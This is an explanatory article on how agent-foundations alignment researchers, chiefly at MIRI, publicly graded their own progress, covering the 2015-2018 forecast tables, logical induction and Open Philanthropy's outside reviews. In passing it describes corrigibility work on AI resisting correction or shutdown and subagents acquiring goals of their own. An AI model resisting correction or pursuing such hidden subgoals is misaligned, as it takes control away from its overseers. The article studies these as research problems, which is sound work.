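# How agent theory researchers in AI alignment have publicly assessed their own progress

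## The research programme and the people who reported on it

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Its researchers seek a mathematical account of how agents reason, decide and hold goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, such as a person, a chess program or a future machine more capable than both. The work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and a few independent theorists run related programmes. Several of these researchers have published assessments of their progress.

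### Why start with theory

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced the programme on 23 December 2014, together with six supporting papers. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, the two MIRI researchers who wrote the agenda, argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that testing alone cannot justify trust in a machine smarter than its makers, because such a machine will find plans that nobody thought to test for. As a small example, they cite a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by trial and selection, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Its task was to produce an oscillator, but it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers.

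So a designer needs a formal understanding of why the system should behave well, as well as good test results. Soares and Fallenstein divide this understanding into an exact statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but in 2014 they saw an opportunity to work on the problem statement before then.

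Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: a tree of possible moves and a procedure for searching it. The whole tree is infeasible to build, so Shannon's description can't be used directly to play chess, but anyone who wants to justify a shortcut has to know what ideal solution it approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general. They granted that practice has often run ahead of theory and that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but they claimed that some theory has to come first where mistakes kill people.

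John Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Plan* that trial and error works well mainly in fields whose theory is already solid, because the theory reduces the number of things to try. This version of the argument would hold even if nothing dangerous were at stake.

Many people in alignment disagree, and *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects their objections. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment by other methods, suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details, which would mean there is no elegant theory of it to find. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise for anyone to build further layers on them. Wei Dai, whose ideas underlie much of MIRI's decision theory, has worried that the research could speed up AI in general, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own.

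### The six problems of the 2014 agenda

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute or prove. For example, someone with complete plans of a Rube Goldberg machine may still be unable to say which chute the ball will drop out of. Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner who sees every consequence of every hypothesis. Malo Bourgon (2016), reviewing MIRI's work of the previous year, says a good theory should do two things. It should ensure that the probabilities of "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" do not add up to more than 1. It should also lead a reasoner who has seen enough digits of π to guess that 8s and 3s occur equally often, even without a proof.

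Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. The usual ideal predictor, due to Ray Solomonoff, sits outside its environment and considers every computable world, giving more weight to simpler ones. A robot in a room is part of its environment, so it also has to predict the computer that makes its predictions.

Decision theory is the study of what makes an action the best one available. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If the agent treats the other player's move as fixed, it will conclude that it should betray. But the two copies will make the same move, so both would do better by cooperating. The problem is harder if the other player is only a near copy that matches the agent's move 98% of the time.

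Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor smarter than itself. An AI designing a better AI cannot check in advance what the new one will do in every situation, because if it could, the new one would not be smarter. It also cannot rely on the argument that its own reasoning is sound and its successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning must be sound too. In formal logic, that argument leads to contradiction, a difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein call the Löbian obstacle.

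MIRI uses the term "error tolerance" for work on systems that remain correctable when their design is flawed. This includes work on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its operators. The standard toy example is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

Value specification is the problem of getting an AI to learn or represent the goals its designers intend. For example, a system trained on many scenes of happy people, all labelled "good", might learn the goal of building simple animatronic figures that look happy.

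### Embedded agency

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rearranged this list, sorting the institute's research into five categories. Four of them make up what MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they model and act on.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Existing theories of rational action describe him quite well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so no complete model of it fits in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can come to work against the rest.

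Even a trivial choice goes wrong for an agent like Emmy. Suppose a program may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It looks for proofs about what each action would lead to, takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Now let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If the program found a proof of P, it would take the five. P would then be true, because the program does get $5, and because in logic an "if" whose condition is false counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can establish this about itself. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove that a proof of P would imply P, one can prove P outright:

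$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P,$$

where □ stands for "it is provable that". Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds its proof and takes the five. Switching to probabilities doesn't help much. An agent certain that it won't take the ten has to divide by zero to work out what would follow if it did.

Decision theory kept its own heading in the new scheme. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction moved under embedded world-models, which covers how an agent can model a world larger than itself. Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning became parts of robust delegation, which covers handing a task to something smarter. The fourth heading, subsystem alignment, covers agents whose parts acquire goals of their own, as when a system meant to save the world creates a helper whose only goal is to make money. Demski and Garrabrant call the scheme largely a refactoring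 of the older agenda, but it leaves MIRI's reports from before and after 2018 with few headings in common.

### The authors and their funders

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000. At the start of 2015 he, Soares and Fallenstein were its entire research team. Soares began leading MIRI that year and stopped doing research full-time. He was also responsible for predicting how much progress each research area would make. Garrabrant joined in December 2015 and took over the predictions in 2018. Bourgon became chief operating officer in 2016 and later chief executive.

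The others worked mostly outside MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy was one of its research associates in 2015, when the institute began paying people in that role, and *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* still describes her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI. According to her own profile, she now leads research at a small group called CORAL, directs AI research at ALTER, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Wentworth is an independent researcher who writes up his plan for alignment around the end of each year. Steven Byrnes is included more because he reviews his work every year than because of his subject. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) explains that he expects someone will eventually build machines that learn the way the human cortex does, and that he is trying to work out what such machines should find rewarding.

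MIRI depended on donations. Bourgon's review reports the 2015 total of $1,584,109, including $632,011 from a single summer fundraiser, alongside the year's research results. MIRI (2017) combined its strategy update with its annual fundraising appeal. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced both a long statement by Soares on research directions and the opening of that year's fundraiser. An author who is asking for money has a reason to present the year favourably. That doesn't make the reports false, but an admission of failure in them deserves more weight than a claim of success.

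The independent researchers had fewer and smaller sources of funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, reported a $100,000 grant to Kosoy in its *November 2020* grant report and a $35,000 grant to Wentworth in its *May 2021* report. Wentworth's grant was for testing his claim that many different minds would converge on the same concepts. Four of the fund's six managers gave the grant the highest possible score. Kosoy later posted *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* on the site Manifund, asking donors to pay for a third researcher at CORAL, but raised nothing. The Astera Institute and Jed McCaleb have supported Byrnes since August 2022. McCaleb had earlier given MIRI $526,316 in a single year.

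### What would count as progress

Agent foundations researchers, unlike most AI researchers, can't point to a benchmark score or a product. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, calls their goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He couldn't make sense of eight plus infinity at ten, but he could at twenty because he had learned better concepts from mathematicians. His example from MIRI's own work is logical induction, its 2016 method for assigning reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He says that a few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to do that, even in principle. He doesn't claim that engineers use it, and he concedes that the case for such results rests on abstract arguments with only weak support from demonstrations.

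Progress that consists of becoming less confused is hard to show to others. Soares complains that AI has no venue for announcing that one is now a little less confused about something, and that the new insight usually sounds obvious once stated. The researcher who was confused is also the person best placed to report that the confusion has lifted. Referees are scarce too, since the work draws on philosophy, mathematics and computer science, and Rice and Manheim found that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated it. From about 2017, MIRI also kept most new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them, and Soares acknowledged that this would make it harder for prospective donors to tell whether the work was worth supporting.

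Mathematical results are somewhat easier to assess, since a trained outsider can check a proof. But in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein could not yet say which properties a good assignment of probabilities to logical sentences should have, or which were possible. Working out what a solution should look like was part of the problem, so nobody could have written a complete standard beforehand. Progress also can't be measured by counting the accidents the research would prevent. Demski and Garrabrant say that in most cases they are not trying to connect a research problem to a specific way an AI might fail, and they compare their work to science rather than engineering.

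The researchers have also disagreed about what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim distinguish four justifications, each of which implies its own test of success. The most modest is that the research sheds some light on topics that matter for safety, which almost any decent result would satisfy. The second, deconfusion, requires much more, but not necessarily an exact theory. The other two do require an exact theory. One is to build a safe system from the ground up, which requires that we can understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how at least one advanced AI system will act. The other is to predict the behaviour of whatever systems other people build, which requires the same understanding of every advanced AI system. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who defended this last justification, but Wentworth has said he is working towards such a theory. A result could therefore count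 as a success at MIRI and still fall well short of Wentworth's goal.

Byrnes, who has worked on both neuroscience and alignment, finds neuroscience much easier, partly because it has plenty of experimental evidence and its questions are guaranteed to have answers. Alignment has neither advantage, so after a year of little progress a researcher may not know whether the approach was wrong, the problem was hard, or there was no answer to find.

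How much a self-assessment is worth as evidence therefore depends heavily on how its author went about it. Was the standard stated beforehand? Someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that flatters them. Could an outsider check it? A date or a theorem allows this, while a feeling of clarity has to be taken on trust. And did a miss change what the researchers did next? If people, money and plans stay exactly where they were after a failure, the standard was probably not guiding the work. The same questions apply to each of these documents:

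- 2015 to 2018: MIRI's yearly predictions and grades for its research areas, including Bourgon's review of 2015 and the plans of March 2018.
- 2017: MIRI's strategy update and fundraising appeal.
- 2018 and 2023: Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda and her later report on its status.
- November 2018: Soares's *2018 Update*.
- December 2020: MIRI's strategy update, also by Soares.
- From 2021: statements by Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon on the state of alignment theory as a whole.
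- 2021 to 2025: Wentworth's *The Plan* and its yearly successors.
- 2022, 2024 and 2025: Byrnes's reviews of his own research. He skipped 2023, as he mentions in *My AGI safety research* (2024).

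## MIRI's graded yearly predictions, 2015 to 2018

From 2015 to 2018, MIRI compared its progress in each research area with a forecast. This is the only period in which agent theorists have graded themselves area by area. Soares made the forecasts for the first three years, and Garrabrant made those for 2018. MIRI initially rated progress as "limited", "modest" or "sizable". In early 2017 it added two intermediate grades and numbered all five: 1 is limited, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizable.

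Each table cell gives the forecast followed by the reported progress. The 2015 column comes from Bourgon's review of that year, the 2016 column from MIRI's review of 2016, which Bourgon published in March 2017, and the 2017 column from MIRI's March 2018 plans.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | modest / sizable | sizable / sizable | weak-to-modest / weak-to-modest |
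| Decision theory | modest / modest | modest / modest | modest / modest |
| Vingean reflection | modest / modest | limited / modest-to-strong | limited / modest-to-strong |
| Error tolerance | modest / limited | modest / limited | limited / weak-to-modest |
| Value specification | limited / limited | modest / weak-to-modest | limited / limited |

For 2018, Garrabrant used the four categories of embedded agency and a fifth for everything else. MIRI published his grades in 2019, in its review of 2018.

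| Area | Forecast for 2018 | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | modest | weak-to-modest |
| Embedded world-models | modest | limited |
| Robust delegation | weak-to-modest | limited |
| Subsystem alignment | weak-to-modest | weak-to-modest |
| Other | weak-to-modest | weak-to-modest |

### How accurate the forecasts were

Soares made ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016. Five were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. Predicting "modest" every time would have got three right.

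That small lead comes entirely from two cells, value specification in 2015 and logical uncertainty in 2016, where Soares was right and the guess of "modest" was wrong. If each of those cells were a coin toss between the two methods, Soares would win both one time in four. Five hits in ten are consistent with a long-run hit rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, using the usual 95% interval. The cells also aren't independent, because a single discovery can raise the grade in more than one area, as happened in 2016.

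Soares's lead is even smaller when measured by how far each forecast missed. His forecasts missed by a total of ten steps on the five-point scale, while always predicting "modest" would have missed by twelve. This measure is rough because the steps may not be equal in size.

A tougher baseline is to predict that every area will repeat the previous year's grade. Over 2016 and 2017, this rule gets five of the ten grades exactly right, the same as Soares, and misses by seven steps in total, compared with his ten. Whatever Soares knew about the coming year's plans did not make his forecasts more accurate than this rule. Most of his error was in Vingean reflection. He expected limited progress there in 2016 because MIRI had seen no major advance since late 2012, but progress turned out to be modest-to-strong. He forecast limited progress again for 2017, and it was again modest-to-strong.

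In 2018, Garrabrant got two of five forecasts right and was too optimistic in the other three. Over the four years, ten of the twenty forecasts were exactly right, four were too low, and six were too high.

### When the forecasts became public

Soares's expectations for 2015 first appeared in Bourgon's review in mid-2016, next to the grades. In MIRI's August 2016 strategy update, Soares says that earlier that year he had "jotted down" how 2015's progress compared with his expectations. He doesn't say whether he had written the expectations down in 2015, so he may have recalled them afterward, which would make them much weaker evidence than a forecast.

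The 2016 forecasts came out in the same August update. Soares says he made them earlier in the year but gives no date. By August he knew something about how the year had gone, since he told readers to expect "a sizable new logical uncertainty result" once MIRI had finished writing it up. His forecast for logical uncertainty was "sizable", and this is one of the two cells that put him ahead of "always modest". The other is value specification in 2015, which was a low priority that year, so a forecast of limited progress mostly described MIRI's plans.

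Soares promised in the update to publish his forecasts early in the year from 2017 on, and he did. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) dates his forecasts to 21 March and applies them to the rest of the year. MIRI's May 2017 newsletter links to it, so readers had the forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. Garrabrant's forecasts covered February to December 2018 and came out in March.

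The ten forecasts for 2017 and 2018 are therefore a fairer test. Five were right, two were too low and three were too high, exactly the same as for the earlier ten. Predicting "modest" every time would have been right for only one of these ten. The early forecasts were published too late to be checked, but these results show no sign that the delay made them look more accurate.

### Why logical induction got the top grade

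Only logical uncertainty and naturalized induction ever received a 5, in 2015 and again in 2016, both times largely for one line of work. In 2015 MIRI split logical uncertainty into two subproblems, respecting known logical relations and picking up statistical patterns, and found an algorithm for each. Bourgon reports that the two approaches seemed incompatible. In 2016 Garrabrant found a single algorithm that solves both subproblems.

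*Logical Induction* (2016) presents the idea as a market. Every sentence in a formal language, such as "the millionth digit of π is 8", has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the market sets a price for each share, and that price serves as the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A theorem prover works slowly through the consequences of the axioms in the background. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and decide what to buy or sell. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

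A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. To put this exactly, let $D_n$ be the sentences that the theorem prover has proved by day $n$, let $T_i$ be the trades that the trader makes on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects propositional logic and agrees with $D_n$. The trader exploits the prices $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ if the set of possible values of its holdings,

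$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ agrees with } D_n \Big\},$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

This one condition solves both subproblems, because a logical inductor can't keep making mistakes that let a trader profit without limit. Suppose the market charges 60 cents for "this computation outputs a 3" and 60 cents for "this computation outputs a 7". A trader who sells one share of each takes in $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the two claims can't both be true. If the market kept making this mistake about new computations, the trader would gain at least 20 cents every time, without limit. Or suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is 8" stayed at 30 cents however large *n* became. As far as anyone knows, an 8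 turns up about a tenth of the time, so a trader who kept selling would earn about 20 cents a share on average.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, applies the argument to any pattern in logic that a polynomial-time method can find. If prices never came to reflect the pattern, some trader would use it to make money.

A theorem's price can also approach $1 before the theorem is proved. If there is a quick way to generate an endless list of theorems whose proofs are enormously long, a trader who knows the method can buy every theorem on the list at a discount and wait to be paid. To avoid exploitation, the market has to bring the price of the *n*th theorem close to $1 by about day *n*, even if the theorem prover won't reach a proof until much later. Mathematicians do something similar when they become confident of a conjecture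 they can't yet prove.

The result also explains the surprise in Vingean reflection. A logical inductor's own prices are facts about a computation, so it can assign reasonable probabilities to claims about them without paradox. Bourgon says this solved several open "tiling" problems, which concern agents that build successors like themselves. MIRI had planned to give the area less attention in 2016 because it assumed that progress there needed other tools first, and logical induction turned out to be one of those tools.

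*Logical Induction* proves its theorems, so this grade doesn't depend on anyone's feeling of clarity. An important weakness is that the guarantees concern only the long run. A lemma in the paper shows that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so a market could have meaningless prices for a million days and still qualify. The paper's algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

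Neither limitation would have surprised MIRI's researchers. When they answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2016, Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, said that they cared less about whether a method was computationally feasible than about how to solve the problem in principle, for example with unlimited computing power. By that standard, logical induction was a real advance, because it gave the field a precise description of good reasoning where previously there had been only a list of desired properties.

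### Five problems in five years

In June 2015, a week after becoming MIRI's executive director, Soares took questions on the same forum. Asked what advances MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years, he said the milestone he most wanted was a solid theoretical understanding of how to build an aligned AI by brute force, given absurd amounts of computing power. He thought five years was wildly optimistic for that, and added that he would be thrilled by concrete progress in any one of the agenda's topic areas.

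In October 2016 Soares restated this as serious progress, within five years, on any of five open problems:

- reasoning well, in the long run, under logical uncertainty;
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is);
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
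- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

He said that logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them. He didn't say which, but logical uncertainty must be one, and smarter reasoners is the most likely candidate for another, given the results on self-trust.

This standard was better than the yearly forecasts in some ways. Soares had set it publicly, with a clear deadline, more than a year before the paper came out. By his account, MIRI met it almost four years early. Replacing "concrete" with "serious" made the standard stricter, if anything.

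But Soares himself judged what counted as serious, and he gave his verdict during MIRI's annual fundraiser. He had also said what would thrill him but not what would disappoint him, so the standard could be met early, but nothing clearly counted as failing it except five years without results.

### The shortfall in error tolerance

MIRI fell behind its forecasts most clearly on corrigibility, which none of the five problems is about. Soares expected modest progress on error tolerance in 2015 and again in 2016, but MIRI made limited progress both times.

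In the June 2015 session, Soares divided the work needed for an aligned AI into three parts. Designers need to know how to make an AI reliably pursue any chosen goal, even one as simple as producing diamond. They need a way for it to learn human values safely. And because people are bad at getting software right on the first try, designers need the AI to help them correct whatever they see as its flaws, which it won't do by default. Nearly all of MIRI's high grades are for work on the first part.

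Progress on that part alone may even have a downside. Soares said in the same session that a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty would quite likely shorten AI timelines. He accepted this because he preferred ten years with solid foundations to twenty years of hacks patched at the end. That seems reasonable if the whole foundation gets built, but it would seem much less so if MIRI learned how to make machines reason better without learning how to keep them correctable.

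Bourgon suggested that the 2015 result might mean corrigibility was less tractable than MIRI had thought, or that it might first require progress elsewhere. For instance, a corrigible AI may have to model its operators as people who are unsure what their own preferences imply, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty. The advances of early 2016 made him more optimistic. MIRI then had its best year on logical uncertainty but again made only limited progress on error tolerance. This is some evidence that corrigibility is less tractable than MIRI had thought, though researchers had only a few months to apply the new tools to another problem.

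For 2016, MIRI also cited a lack of time. According to Bourgon, the work was still very preliminary, and the team did less research in the second half of the year than planned because writing up results took so long. Soares said MIRI had probably overinvested in writing, which he called a mistake, and named "Logical Induction" as one of the papers it could have written faster. But a lack of time should have slowed every area, and decision theory still met its forecast while Vingean reflection far exceeded it.

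MIRI responded to these results. In 2016 it had started a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which focused mainly on error tolerance and value specification. Taylor led it, and MIRI planned to give it about half of its research effort. After a second year of limited progress, Soares lowered his forecast for error tolerance to "limited", and this time the area did slightly better than expected. According to MIRI's review of 2017, published in November 2018, the institute then reduced its work on the new agenda because it seemed less tractable than the others. The researchers working on it moved to other projects.

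Garrabrant's new categories made the shortfall much harder to see. He put most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification under robust delegation, and a category's grade depends on its largest result. In 2016 Soares had forecast 1, 3 and 3 for the three old areas, and they received 4, 1 and 2. Taking the highest number in each set gives a forecast of 3 and a grade of 4, which are only one point apart. For 2015 the merged forecast and grade are both 3, so the first shortfall in error tolerance no longer shows. MIRI warned readers about this when it introduced the categories, and said that the 2016 results should count as "multiple prediction failures".

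Garrabrant also made forecasts for 2018 in the old categories, including weak-to-modest progress in error tolerance, but the review a year later graded only the new categories. It graded robust delegation as a whole "limited". Since a category's grade depends on its largest result, error tolerance probably did no better than that, which would make three shortfalls in four years.

### What the grades meant and who gave them

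MIRI never defined how large a result had to be to count as "modest" or "sizable". Its 2017 update did explain that when results are combined, only the largest one in an area counts, so ten modest results in a year still make a modest year. It also explained that three limited grades don't add up to a modest one.

An outsider has to infer what the grades mean from examples. Progress in decision theory was graded modest in 2015, when one of the results was Andrew Critch's proof that a wide range of programs that can read each other's source code, even with limited computing resources, can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without leaving themselves open to exploitation. In 2018 the area's largest public result was a version of the same game in which programs receive a lower payoff if they model each other, and Garrabrant called the progress weak-to-modest. It seems plausible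 that the earlier result is bigger, but someone who thought both deserved the same grade would have no rule to appeal to.

The change of scale also affected the hit rate. Soares's forecasts for 2016 used only the three original ratings, while the grades for that year also used the two new ones. He forecast modest progress on value specification, and the grade was weak-to-modest. On the old scale the grader would have had to choose between limited and modest, and a grade of modest would have counted as a hit.

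According to the 2017 update, the forecasts also depended on both how many hours MIRI meant to spend on an area and how easy Soares thought progress would be. An area could therefore miss its forecast because the problem was hard or because people were busy with something else. Each forecast was a single number standing for a range of possibilities. For naturalized induction in 2017, Soares thought small gains were most likely and a large new insight was unlikely. If he had published those probabilities, readers could have scored how confident he was as well as whether he was right.

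The forecaster was always one of the graders. Soares set MIRI's priorities, forecast the results and judged the progress made in 2015. He and Garrabrant gave the grades up to 2017, the best of which resulted from Garrabrant's own discovery. In 2018 Garrabrant was both forecaster and grader. He was also the research lead for agent foundations and had co-written some of the work under review.

The grades don't look generous, although this arrangement would have made generosity easy. The error tolerance work of 2015 included *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate. A leading AI conference accepted it, but MIRI still graded the year's progress in the area as limited. Garrabrant could have raised the 2018 grade for embedded world-models from 1 to 2 because of a result by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat had found a way for a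 Bayesian reasoner to assign probabilities to mathematical claims without letting someone who chooses which proofs to reveal push its beliefs back and forth forever. Garrabrant thought the result deserved a 2 but credited it to 2017, when Eisenstat produced it, even though the write-up came in 2018.

MIRI's review of 2017 mistakenly lists the 2016 forecast for embedded world-models as 3, while the two earlier posts list it as 5. The wrong number makes progress appear to have exceeded the forecast, when it matched it. This was probably a copying error, and readers could catch it because the earlier posts were public.

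Soares also used measures other than grades. When someone asked in 2015 how MIRI measured its success internally, he listed several things that can be counted, including papers, forum posts, conference publications and the size of the research team. He also included progress on the core technical problems, but called it "a very fuzzy metric" and said this was a reason to track the others. The counts are easier to check but are weaker evidence of whether the research is working. For example, MIRI's researchers and collaborators made 139 top-level posts on its research forum in 2015, but that number doesn't show whether any of the posts solved anything.

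### Nondisclosure and the end of the grading

From 2017 the grades covered only part of MIRI's research. Soares's forecasts for that year left out the new directions MIRI was keeping private, partly to avoid speeding up AI in general. The grades could include results MIRI hadn't written up yet, but only if MIRI expected to publish them soon.

A low grade could now mean either that MIRI had found little or that it had released little. In 2018, MIRI kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts. That could explain some or all of his three overestimates, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. MIRI said that the grades were not a good guide to its overall progress. It did not grade the private directions, and said only that progress on them had been "steady and significant", though a good deal slower than it would have liked.

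In the same review, MIRI announced that it would register no new predictions for 2019 because it was hard to predict what it would disclose. That is a fair reason not to forecast public results, but MIRI could still have written down forecasts for all its research, including the private work, at the start of the year and published them once secrecy no longer mattered. The grading ended just as more of the research became private, and 2018 was the last year with both forecasts and grades.

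### Staffing goals

In mid-2015, MIRI planned to expand its core research team to about ten people and to hire one or two specialists in type theory, a branch of logic used in proof-checking software. The team grew from three to six that year. In March 2017, Bourgon counted seven members, including junior fellows, and expected to reach ten within three or four months. He had put off hiring a type theorist for at least another six months. MIRI's review of 2017 names five new research staff but doesn't give a total to compare with the goal of ten.

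MIRI's hiring goals kept growing in the meantime. In October 2016 Bourgon spoke of a research team of 13 to 17 in the medium term. A year later MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. Three had joined by the time MIRI published its review of 2018, in which it lowered the most likely number of additions to between six and eight.

Another of MIRI's 2015 goals was to get public feedback from independent researchers on its agenda and early results. The Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders, published reviews in September 2016, and Bourgon described them as "generally quite critical".

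## What outside reviewers said of the same results

In 2016, the year MIRI published its first grades, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review some of the same work. It was considering a grant to MIRI and found the research especially difficult to evaluate because few people clearly had the right background.

### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy looked at five results from the previous 18 months:

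- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on software that reasons about its own proofs
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy
- *Inductive Coherence*, on assigning probabilities that respect known logical relations
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on picking up statistical patterns in computations
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

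All five belong to what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that leaves out error tolerance and value specification.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI chose the five results as particularly noteworthy. But Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so that it could judge what further hires might add. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have co-written. Soares, by contrast, recalled counting *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, because MIRI cared mainly about how the two fit together. He also recalled submitting a game theory paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which Open Philanthropy left out. He thought it more likely to impress academics than any of the four written papers Open Philanthropy read.

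Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) read each written paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics, seven of them computer science professors. None of the academics saw the work on logical induction, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer.

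Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, told Soares in advance what each group would judge. The academics would assess the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Beckstead asked only the advisers whether the work reduced risk from AI, and he also asked them how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda on its own terms.

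### The mathematics

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three finished papers. The academics liked the paper on HOL, a formal logic used in proof-checking software, best. A program that has to prove each new version of itself sound before installing it faces the Löbian obstacle, so it can't simply prove the soundness of a successor that uses the same logic.

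Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by embedding a copy of HOL inside HOL and assuming that *n* inaccessible cardinals, which are enormous infinite sets, exist. Anything the inner copy can prove using *n* of them is true outside it, provided that *n* + 1 exist. Each version of the program can therefore check the next by using up one cardinal, so a larger *n* allows more rounds of checking. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

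The academics were much less impressed by the other two papers, which cover the two halves of logical uncertainty. In MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), Bourgon called the split into those halves probably the year's most important advance. So MIRI gave its top grade to the area with the weaker reviews, and a grade of only "modest" to Vingean reflection, the area closest to the HOL paper.

One academic said the theorems in *Inductive Coherence* seemed correct but saw no reason to want the properties they establish. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. Its guarantees cover only what the probabilities eventually converge to, so someone who has to act early can't tell how far the current probability is from its final value. The other academic was "not extremely impressed" and wanted to see a natural example in which the method did better than older ones.

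In *Asymptotic Convergence*, a forecaster predicts the results of computations but learns each answer only after a delay, and the delays grow without limit. The paper shows that no forecaster can always keep up with the best expert in a pool. One academic called this trivial. If the *n*th answer takes about $e^n$ steps to arrive, the forecaster has seen only about $\log T$ answers by step $T$. The paper then assumes that one expert in the pool makes the best possible predictions, and gives an algorithm whose predictions converge to that expert's. The same academic found gaps in the proof, including a step that treats a random quantity as fixed, but suspected that MIRI could repair them with considerable effort. A second academic thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

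These two academics didn't fully agree with each other either. The first listed earlier work that already allowed unbounded delays, while the second knew of none. The first also thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results, and longer to write a correct proof.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded most of these criticisms. He agreed that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the latter paper's authors, posted clarifications. Soares said he agreed with nearly all of the harshest review, the one with the estimate of a day or two. He did not accept the complaint about running time. The ideal predictors MIRI started from can't be computed at all, so he counted even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress.

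The first academic had asked why the paper didn't use the exponentially weighted average, a standard method that gives more weight to experts with smaller past errors. Soares also rejected this suggestion, saying the method fails on an example in the paper. In that example, the answers come in longer and longer runs, and a single fair coin toss settles each run, so the best forecast for a new run is 50%.

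Suppose the penalty is the squared error, so a forecast of 50% adds a penalty of ¼ per answer, and suppose a run of $R$ heads follows $L$ earlier answers. An expert who always predicts heads has a total penalty of at most $L$, while an expert who always says 50% has a total of $(L+R)/4$. Once $R$ exceeds $3L$, the wrong expert has the lower total, and the standard method relies on that expert for the next toss. Soares therefore appears to be right.

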